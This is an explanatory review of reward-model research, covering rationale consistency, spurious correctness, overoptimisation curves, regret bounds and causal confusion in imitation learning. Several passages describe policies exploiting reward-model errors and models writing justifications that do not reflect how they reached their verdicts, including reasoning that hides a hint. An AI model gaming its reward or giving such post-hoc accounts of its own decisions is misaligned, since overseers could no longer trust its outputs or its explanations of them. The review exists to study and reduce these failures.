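The rationale reward is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. For each matching reason, the algorithm calculates what share of the list up to that point matches. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of points the human evaluators made. Suppose the evaluators made four points and a model lists three reasons. If the first and third match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.29.

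| Rationale consistency on | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict × rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |

Training on verdicts alone made the models' stated reasons less like people's. Adding the rationale reward helped a lot on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. On creative writing, it mainly prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused, and raised consistency only 0.014 above the starting level. Much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore have come from learning what that dataset's evaluators tend to mention.

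Training also changed the kind of reasons the model gave. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other was 17.76% before training, 61.97% after verdict-only training, and 0.05% after training with the rationale reward. The drop to 0.05% is not very impressive, because GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems, and a model that learns to match lists of faults will naturally stop giving praise. This can't explain the rise under verdict-only training, where the reward didn't depend on the lists.

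It may explain part of the fall in rationale consistency, however. In one comparison of two descriptions of a fighting-game character, the evaluators complained that the worse one left out a section. After verdict-only training, the model praised the better description for including all the required sections, but it got no credit for this. It also got no credit for pointing out two real typos in the worse description, because the evaluators hadn't listed them. So a model can score lower on rationale consistency because it expresses a reason differently or notices other real faults.

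*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with a different design. Its reward model lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and then gives a verdict. The researchers taught Qwen3-8B this format with example judgments, then trained it further with reinforcement learning under several rewards. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3.

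| Training | Label accuracy | Reference reasons recovered | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Examples, then verdict reward only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Examples, then verdict + reasons reward | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Examples, then verdict × reasons reward | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

In 1,000 comparisons, the model trained only on examples would give 745 correct verdicts, about 80 of them spurious. After further training on verdicts alone, it would give 751, about 169 of them spurious. Although the model would give six more correct verdicts, the number with matching reasons would fall from about 665 to about 582.

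Verdict-only training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%. Some wrong answers in RM-Bench are written in a fuller style than the right ones. The lower score therefore fits the idea that the model had begun to rely more on superficial features, though the drop is small.

### Why rewarding reasons improves verdicts

Training on reasons taught models more than how to write better explanations, because their verdicts also improved. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with and without the rationale reward received almost identical verdict rewards on the training data. But on new cases, the rationale reward raised average accuracy across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and logical judgments, from 76.8% to 82.9% for the smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger one.

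The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also improved verdicts. A correct verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments are similar enough to the human ones. To avoid needing human explanations for every comparison, the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. The reward model's results on seven benchmarks average 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the results it lists.) The bonus also made the critiques more varied, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs instead of 1,633 without it. The critiques became more critical too, using words like "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

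One explanation for these gains is that the models learned to look for what people look for. Another is that rewarding reasons provides more training signal. In these experiments, the model judges each pair eight times, and the training algorithm reinforces the judgments that score above the group's average. If all eight verdicts are correct, a verdict-only reward gives each attempt 1, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that pair. A reward for reasons still ranks the eight attempts, which could help even if the preferred reasons weren't especially human.

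In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved verdicts without using human explanations, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to check whether a critique's claims are true, whether it covers the important issues, and whether it supports the verdict. The last check gives each criterion a weight. For code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

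Suppose a critique favors answer A but shows only that A is clearer. B could be better on everything else, so the worst-case balance is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, and the critique doesn't support its verdict. If it shows that A is more correct and follows instructions better, the worst-case balance is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30, and A wins even if B is better in every other way.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, DeCert raised RM-Bench accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0% for a Llama model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for a Qwen model. It also made the critiques somewhat more like people's. A score for how well the critiques recover the points people made, which gives more credit to points listed early, rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262. Since the training used no human explanations, some of this agreement must come from faults that any careful reader would find in the answers. Both explanations may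 therefore be partly right.

### What the reference reasons represent

High rationale consistency means that a model's stated reasons resemble people's stated reasons, but people may not have judged for the reasons they stated. The rheumatologists' descriptions of their own policies, for example, predicted their judgments poorly. HelpSteer3's evaluators explained one choice at a time, which is easier than describing a general policy, but they could still have formed an impression and then looked for faults.

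Writing an explanation may also change the judgment. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators judge more carefully when they have to give reasons. If so, HelpSteer3's explanations may describe its evaluators' choices fairly well but be a poorer guide to choices in datasets where people only click on the better answer.

AI models also shaped the reference reasons. GPT-5 selected which of the evaluators' comments counted as points, which may have given it an advantage in Wang and colleagues' test, where it was among the highest-scoring models. The researchers checked 93 of its lists and found that they faithfully reflected the original explanations. For the creative-writing comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash consolidated the human comments instead, and the ranking of models stayed similar. This suggests that any advantage was modest, although the ranking could have stayed similar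 even if every list left out the same kinds of comment.

The problem is more serious for *RIGHTDIFF*. Chen and colleagues had one Qwen model write the reference reasons for training a Qwen reward model, and another match the reward model's reasons to them. For the HelpSteer3 test, they used comparisons on which human annotators agreed, but a third Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference list of decisive differences. The reward model's 79.6% recall shows that it learned to find differences that a larger Qwen model listed as decisive, which may not be the ones people used.

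This also affects the fall from 68.3% to 54.1%. The model had just learned from examples that a Qwen model wrote, so any later training that didn't reward the same kind of reason could have made its reasons less like those examples. Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence because their models hadn't first learned to imitate reference reasons, yet training on verdicts alone still made the models' reasons less like the evaluators'.

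### Whether the written reason produces the verdict

Even if the reference reasons were perfect, a model could write them down and still decide for other reasons. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward based only on text can't distinguish reasoning that produced an answer from a justification added afterwards. Rationale consistency has the same limitation.

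When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict discouraged this, but a model can also earn the combined reward by reaching a verdict on other grounds and then writing the points evaluators would mention.

Research on other tasks suggests that language models sometimes choose an answer first and then justify it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes leading models that cited different facts for two versions of a question, in ways that supported a biased answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) discusses models that defend an answer hinted at in the question without mentioning the hint.

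Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers steered the model's internal activity along the direction linked to the decision, the behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The model's reasoning then often justified the new decision.

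A probe's success doesn't mean the model has already settled on an answer, though. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on calculation tasks, the answer a model would itself give usually became stably correct only near the end of its reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no early decisions in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, a probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. The experiment failed one of its control checks, so these percentages are only suggestive.

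*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) separates three claims about an AI judge's internal activity: that researchers can tell from it which answer is better, that altering it can change the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach its own verdict. The experiments support the first two claims but not the third. They also do not show how much the written assessment contributes to the verdict.

Sun and colleagues edited what the judge reads, which is easier than changing its internal activity. They made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs, so that an important issue changed, and checked whether the critique changed too. DeCert raised the share of critiques that changed from 64.5% to 88.9% for the Llama model and from 87.2% to 93.4% for the Qwen model. A critique that responds to the evidence is more useful than a stock explanation, but the verdict could respond to the same edit through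 a separate process. Sun and colleagues say their results don't establish that the critiques reflect how the model decides.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, kept the texts fixed and changed information that shouldn't matter. Five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries, each summary labeled as the work of a language model or of older software. In most tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so the labels were unrelated to quality. When the researchers gave false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The explanations also changed with the labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same, so they were not a stable record of what had decided it. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

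Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes with quotations from the texts before scoring the summaries, and told them to base their scores only on those notes. The judges now changed far fewer of their verdicts, between 5% and 22%, but this may partly be because they had fewer preferences to revise. In tests without labels, the notes also led them to call most pairs equal, which they had almost never done before. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, without first committing them to notes, made them more likely to favour a summary that someone had padded or reworded to sound confident.

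A simpler check is to ask a reward model for its verdict without an assessment. An unchanged verdict could mean that the assessment made no difference, or that the model found the same error both times, once in writing and once internally. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already strongly favoured one answer, and that unchanged answers did not consistently coincide with unfaithful reasoning.

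The most direct test would be to change the written assessment without changing the two answers. In the French Revolution example, a researcher could stop the model before its verdict, replace the sentence praising A's structure with one praising B's, and let the model continue. If it still chose A, the sentence about structure probably didn't decide the verdict. If it switched to B, the written reason could at least influence the verdict. The researcher would also need to insert irrelevant sentences for comparison, because a model might switch after any unexpected change to its text.

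None of the experiments on judges described here included that kind of edit. Tapwal and colleagues' experiment with fixed notes comes closest, because the judges were told to score from the notes alone. But the judges could still see the summaries while scoring, so they could have ignored the notes they had written.

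## What happens when a system is optimised against a reward model?

A test of label accuracy uses answers collected in advance. During training, the policy produces the answers, and they change as it learns which ones score highly. If the reward model scores some rare kind of answer too highly, the policy may learn to produce that kind most of the time.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 contains a flaw, such as an invented quotation, and the reward model wrongly ranks every flawed candidate above every sound one. A random pair contains one flawed and one sound answer about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the reward model could still have a label accuracy of 98%. But best-of-n sampling returns a flawed answer whenever at least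 one candidate is flawed, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ if the candidates are independent.

| Candidates | Chance of returning a flawed answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A flaw this common would probably show up in the preference data. Among 30,000 comparisons, about 600 would pit a flawed answer against a sound one, and the reward model could learn from them if evaluators noticed the flaw. A flaw in 1 answer out of 10,000 would appear in only about six such comparisons. Best-of-100 sampling would rarely find it either, but reinforcement learning can, because it changes how often the policy gives each answer. When the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the score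 and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and the flawed answers score 10 points more than all the others, their share rises from 0.01% to about 69%. (In practice, training might never stumble on such an answer, and then it couldn't reinforce it.)

Hoffman's square-root formula carries the same risk. It drops the sign of the sum, so someone using it to find the highest-rated patient could pick the one whose sum was furthest below zero.

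### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation means raising a reward model's score so far that true quality suffers. The classic measurements of it come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

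At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Later it levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

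Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates. The whole gain is gone by d = 4, which would take about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

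Random noise in the proxy's scores can't easily explain the decline. Suppose a proxy score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean will then average 1 point above the mean in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, though by less than the increase in score. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as its scores rise.

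Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline happens when optimisation takes the policy outside the training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Here a paramorphic model fails on unfamiliar cases, which is a different kind of error from the random inconsistency that Dawes's equations removed from human judges. However, the researchers inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not trace the decline to particular cues.

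Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help, since they would cover the new kinds of answer the policy has started giving. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts this benefit, but they didn't test it. Their experiment also leaves out any gap between what evaluators choose and what they want, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition.

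### What later work changed

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the KL divergence allowed, the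 average improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

With 30,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 6.4, so the improvement can't exceed about 3.6 standard deviations however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to only about 4.2. Developers with more data should therefore let the policy move further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

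It is unrealistic to assume that rewards are independent, because learning about one answer would then reveal nothing about any other. Even so, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

### Low average error and high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a reward model with a low average error can still lead to poor choices. They measure this by regret, which is how much less true reward a system earns than a good alternative policy would. The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, over the answers that the original policy gives to a prompt.

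Suppose that in the best-of-100 example a sound answer is worth 0.9 and the reward model scores it correctly, while a flawed answer is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. Only 1% of the original policy's answers are flawed, so ε² is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. A policy that always gave sound answers would average 0.9. Taking one of the original policy's answers at random averages 0.891, so its regret is 0.009. With the reward model and its average error unchanged, best-of-100 sampling gives a sound answer only 37% of the time, so its regret is about 0.57.

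The error grows because ε² weights each mistake by how often the original policy gives that answer, while optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores. A standard inequality limits how much a change of policy can increase the error:

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × ε²)

C is the average, over the new policy's answers, of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original one. If the policy hasn't changed, C is 1 and the limit is √0.01 = 0.1. If the new policy gives only flawed answers, each is 100 times as common as before, so C is 100 and the limit is 1, which equals the error in the example. A low ε² therefore guarantees good results only if the policy can't make rare answers much more common, or if ε² is small enough to offset that increase.

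For best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues show that regret is at most about the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second, √(n × ε²), grows with n because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. They construct cases in which regret grows at about this second rate. These are worst cases, and a reward model that erred only by scoring answers too low might not cause this harm.

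They also designed a sampling method that makes high-scoring answers more likely but limits how far any answer's probability can rise. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. But developers still have to choose how strict to make the limit, and the best setting depends on the reward model's error, which they usually don't know.

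### Two reward models with equal accuracy

If optimisation exploits a reward model's mistakes, two reward models with the same label accuracy could train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example, comparing Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge, with RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model. According to *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM-32B, the model's training rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning behind them.

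| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Label accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Label accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B would each give about 745 correct verdicts. The reasons would also match people's for about 445 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, but for only about 306 of RRM-32B's.

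The researchers used each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the reward model compared the chatbot's answer with one that another system had written in advance. The chatbot received +1 if the reward model preferred its answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for answers that were much too long. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general conversation, the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

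Lai and colleagues illustrate spurious correctness with the example of a user whose presentation went badly. A reward model scores a sympathetic answer above a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained on many such scores could learn to write lists instead of showing concern.

To measure spurious correctness, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgment for each comparison and check whether the reward model's reasons covered its decisive points. For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote these judgments by combining human evaluators' comments. The other two datasets contain only verdicts, so Gemini saw which answer had won and worked out why it might be better. For 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, Gemini's checks agreed well with people's, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect).

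The wider results show that label accuracy varies much less than spurious correctness does.

| Model | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% |
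| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Stronger models tended to give better reasons. Lai and colleagues also say that models do better when they reason before answering. This was true of GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all three datasets when it reasoned first. Gemini 3 Pro's result means little because the model was compared with judgments it had written itself. The percentages also depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 12.4% by this method, whereas the comparison with human critiques described earlier found flawed critiques behind 26% of its correct verdicts.

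### Training reward models on reasons

Lai and colleagues' remedy, R-Align, gives a reward model in training 1 point if its verdict is correct and a second model finds that its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the second model during training because using Gemini for every judgment would have cost too much. They trained two Qwen3 models this way and trained others on verdicts alone for comparison. They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B as a chatbot and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. Its average before this training was 53.9.

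| Reward model | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Chatbot's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
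| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

R-Align produced the best chatbot overall at both reward-model sizes. The biggest improvements over the original chatbot were on WildBench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general conversation that normally use language models as judges. Those judges' scores may reflect the same preferences as the reference reasons, which Gemini wrote. But mathematics scores also fell less with R-Align. On one set of competition problems, the original chatbot scored 67.6. Training it against the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on verdicts lowered its score to 58.3, while using the R-Align version lowered it only to 64.2. On instruction-following, R-Align at that size did worse than training on verdicts (26.9 against 30.3).

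### Whether poor reasons caused the collapse

Lai and colleagues say that high rates of spurious correctness "directly drive policy degeneration". Their strongest statistical evidence is that the share of HelpSteer3 comparisons on which a reward model got both the verdict and the reasons right correlated at .95 with the chatbot's average score, while label accuracy alone correlated at .37. But these figures come from a handful of reward models, and label accuracy looks like a poor guide mainly because of the collapse with RRM-32B. For the six reward models in the table above, the correlations are about .90 for getting both right and .81 for label accuracy.

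The table also contains evidence against the causal claim. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, and from 20.1% to 29.0% on RewardBench 2. If poor reasons directly harmed the chatbot, its score should have fallen, but it rose from 59.1 to 59.4. A difference that small may be chance, and the increase in label accuracy might have offset some of the harm. Still, chatbots improved overall when trained with reward models whose spurious correctness was 45% or more. So either RRM-32B's 59.0% lies beyond some threshold, or something else contributed to the collapse.

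RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size, starting model and training data as well as in their reasons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that such differences can matter a great deal. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at .87 with results from best-of-16 sampling, but some high-scoring models among the 17 used for reinforcement learning trained poor policies. Performance dropped most when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the chatbot it trained, while RRM-32B started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on the output of its own model, DeepSeek-R1. The comparisons between R-Align and verdict-only training avoid this problem because both reward models start from the same model.

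*Reward Reasoning Model* also reports successful reinforcement learning with its own models as judges, including better results on a test of difficult science questions. So training against this kind of reward model doesn't always cause the collapse. The setup may have mattered, since that paper proposes rating the policy's answers by comparing them with one another, while Lai and colleagues compared each with a fixed answer from another system.

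The spread of a reward model's scores may also affect the result. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers. For example, a reward model might score nonsense at −1 and three sensible answers at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order. It ranks every answer correctly, but a policy that already writes sensible answers will learn from it very slowly because their scores are so close. A second reward model that scores the same three answers −0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 gets one pair wrong but pushes the policy much more strongly away from the worst of the three.

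Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. They tested this by taking ArmoRM as the true reward and compressing its scores without changing their order. The compressed version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Over the same amount of training, it improved a policy significantly less than reward models with variances of up to 0.63, one of which ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. With longer training, though, inaccurate reward models can lose this advantage because the policy begins to exploit their errors.

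A narrow spread of rewards explains slow learning but not a collapse. RRM-32B's rewards rose steadily, so the chatbot was clearly learning something from it. Spread could more easily explain the smaller differences in the table. When every reward is +1 or −1, the variance is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the chatbot's answers that win. The variance is 1 when half the answers win but only 0.19 when 95% do. R-Align may have made the reward models count fewer answers as wins, which would keep q closer to one half and help the chatbot go on learning, regardless of how good the models' reasons were.

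R-Align also gave the reward models more information. Its references identified the faults that Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger judge than either Qwen model, treated as decisive. On RewardBench 2, the larger model's label accuracy was 92.0% with R-Align and 88.1% with verdict-only training. The chatbots may have benefited from more accurate verdicts, or from the information Gemini supplied, rather than from reward models whose reasoning matched people's.

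A reward model can also train a good policy without writing any reasons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reasoned about short stories before giving a verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached higher peak ratings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training.

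Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by rewarding only correct verdicts, which made reward models' stated reasons less like people's in other experiments. So their result could fit Lai and colleagues' explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the reasons. They also trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms. The large model that rated the policies was a verdict-only judge trained on Reddit votes, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did well. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

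### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test whether reward models with better reasons produce better policies, researchers could start from one language model and train three sets of reward models on the same comparisons. They would reward the first set for correct verdicts alone, the second for correct verdicts with the reasons that human evaluators gave, and the third for correct verdicts with equally detailed reasons that a stronger AI model wrote and the evaluators did not mention. From each set, the researchers would pick reward models with equal label accuracy and equal spread, measured on answers from the policy to be trained. They would then train several policies with each chosen reward model and have people compare the results without knowing which reward model was used.

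If the second set trained the best policies, human reasons would matter in themselves. If the second and third sets did equally well, the benefit would come from detailed feedback of any kind. If all three did equally well once accuracy and spread were matched, the reasons would matter only through their effect on accuracy and spread. To test spread separately, the researchers could compress or stretch the differences between one reward model's scores without changing their order, as Razin and colleagues did. With rewards of +1 and −1, they could instead replace the fixed answers with better or worse ones.

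A reward model's written reasons may not be what produces its verdicts, so even a clear win for the second set wouldn't show that policies exploit the cues in its poor reasons. Researchers could test for this during training. If the reward model often cites lists as a strength, researchers could measure whether the policy starts to write more of them, then rewrite the lists as paragraphs and run the reward model again. If many wins became losses, and people thought the two versions equally good, the policy would have been earning rewards for the lists themselves.

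## Do imitation learners copy an expert's reasons or only the expert's behaviour?

Developers can avoid a reward model's mistakes by training an imitation learner, which copies an expert directly. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. But the training and test cases come from the expert's behaviour, while a system in use meets situations that its own actions have produced. Optimising against a reward model has the same difficulty.

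### How small errors add up

Suppose a driving system picks the wrong action 0.1% of the time in situations like those in its training data. One wrong action may take the car slightly off course, where the road looks different from anything in that data, making further errors more likely. The table compares a system that immediately recovers from every error with one that never recovers.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps, no recovery |
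|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If the policy doesn't recover from its mistakes, doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. A year later, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert marks what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the developers add these examples to the training data.

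In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a more favourable result for plain cloning, that its losses need not grow with the length of the task. This holds if the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent, if that set of policies isn't too complex, and if the total reward at stake stays the same as the task gets longer.

Compounding errors don't show that a learner has the wrong reasons, because a learner that relied on exactly the expert's cues could still fail on a stretch of road unlike any in its training data.

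### Causal confusion

A learner can also rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without influencing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A learner that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

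In an invented example, a driver stops ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, braking for ten frames each time. A light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it gets 98% of the frames right. On the road, a car following this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking.

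De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks, including a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. Some learners also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number on the screen. All the learners predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action improved the learner's predictions of the expert but made it play worse.

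An earlier study by another team, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, had found the same pattern in a realistic driving game.

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

They call this strong evidence of causal confusion. It is good evidence that a learner can predict the expert's actions well and still drive badly, but the study didn't isolate the cue that caused the failure. A learner that used past positions sensibly might also have failed once its own driving produced an unfamiliar history.

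To find which inputs cause the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Each subset left visible is one hypothesis about what those inputs are. They then ran the network with different inputs hidden and favoured the versions that earned the most reward, or asked the expert about situations where the versions' actions differed most. They compressed the Atari screens to 30 or 50 numbers, which still allow over a billion subsets, so they estimated each number's contribution separately.

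On the hill and hopping robot tasks, a few dozen trial runs brought performance close to normal, and the method identified the true causes. Asking the expert also helped on these two tasks, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the hill and tens of thousands for the robot. Asking the expert did not help on the Atari games.

Choosing a version of the learner by its reward finds the inputs that help it succeed. These might include some that the expert ignored, so the method doesn't quite recover the expert's reasons. Here the helpful inputs matched the ones the expert used, partly because the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves.

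The misleading cue can also be an object in the scene rather than a past action. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which will work until someone moves the bowl.

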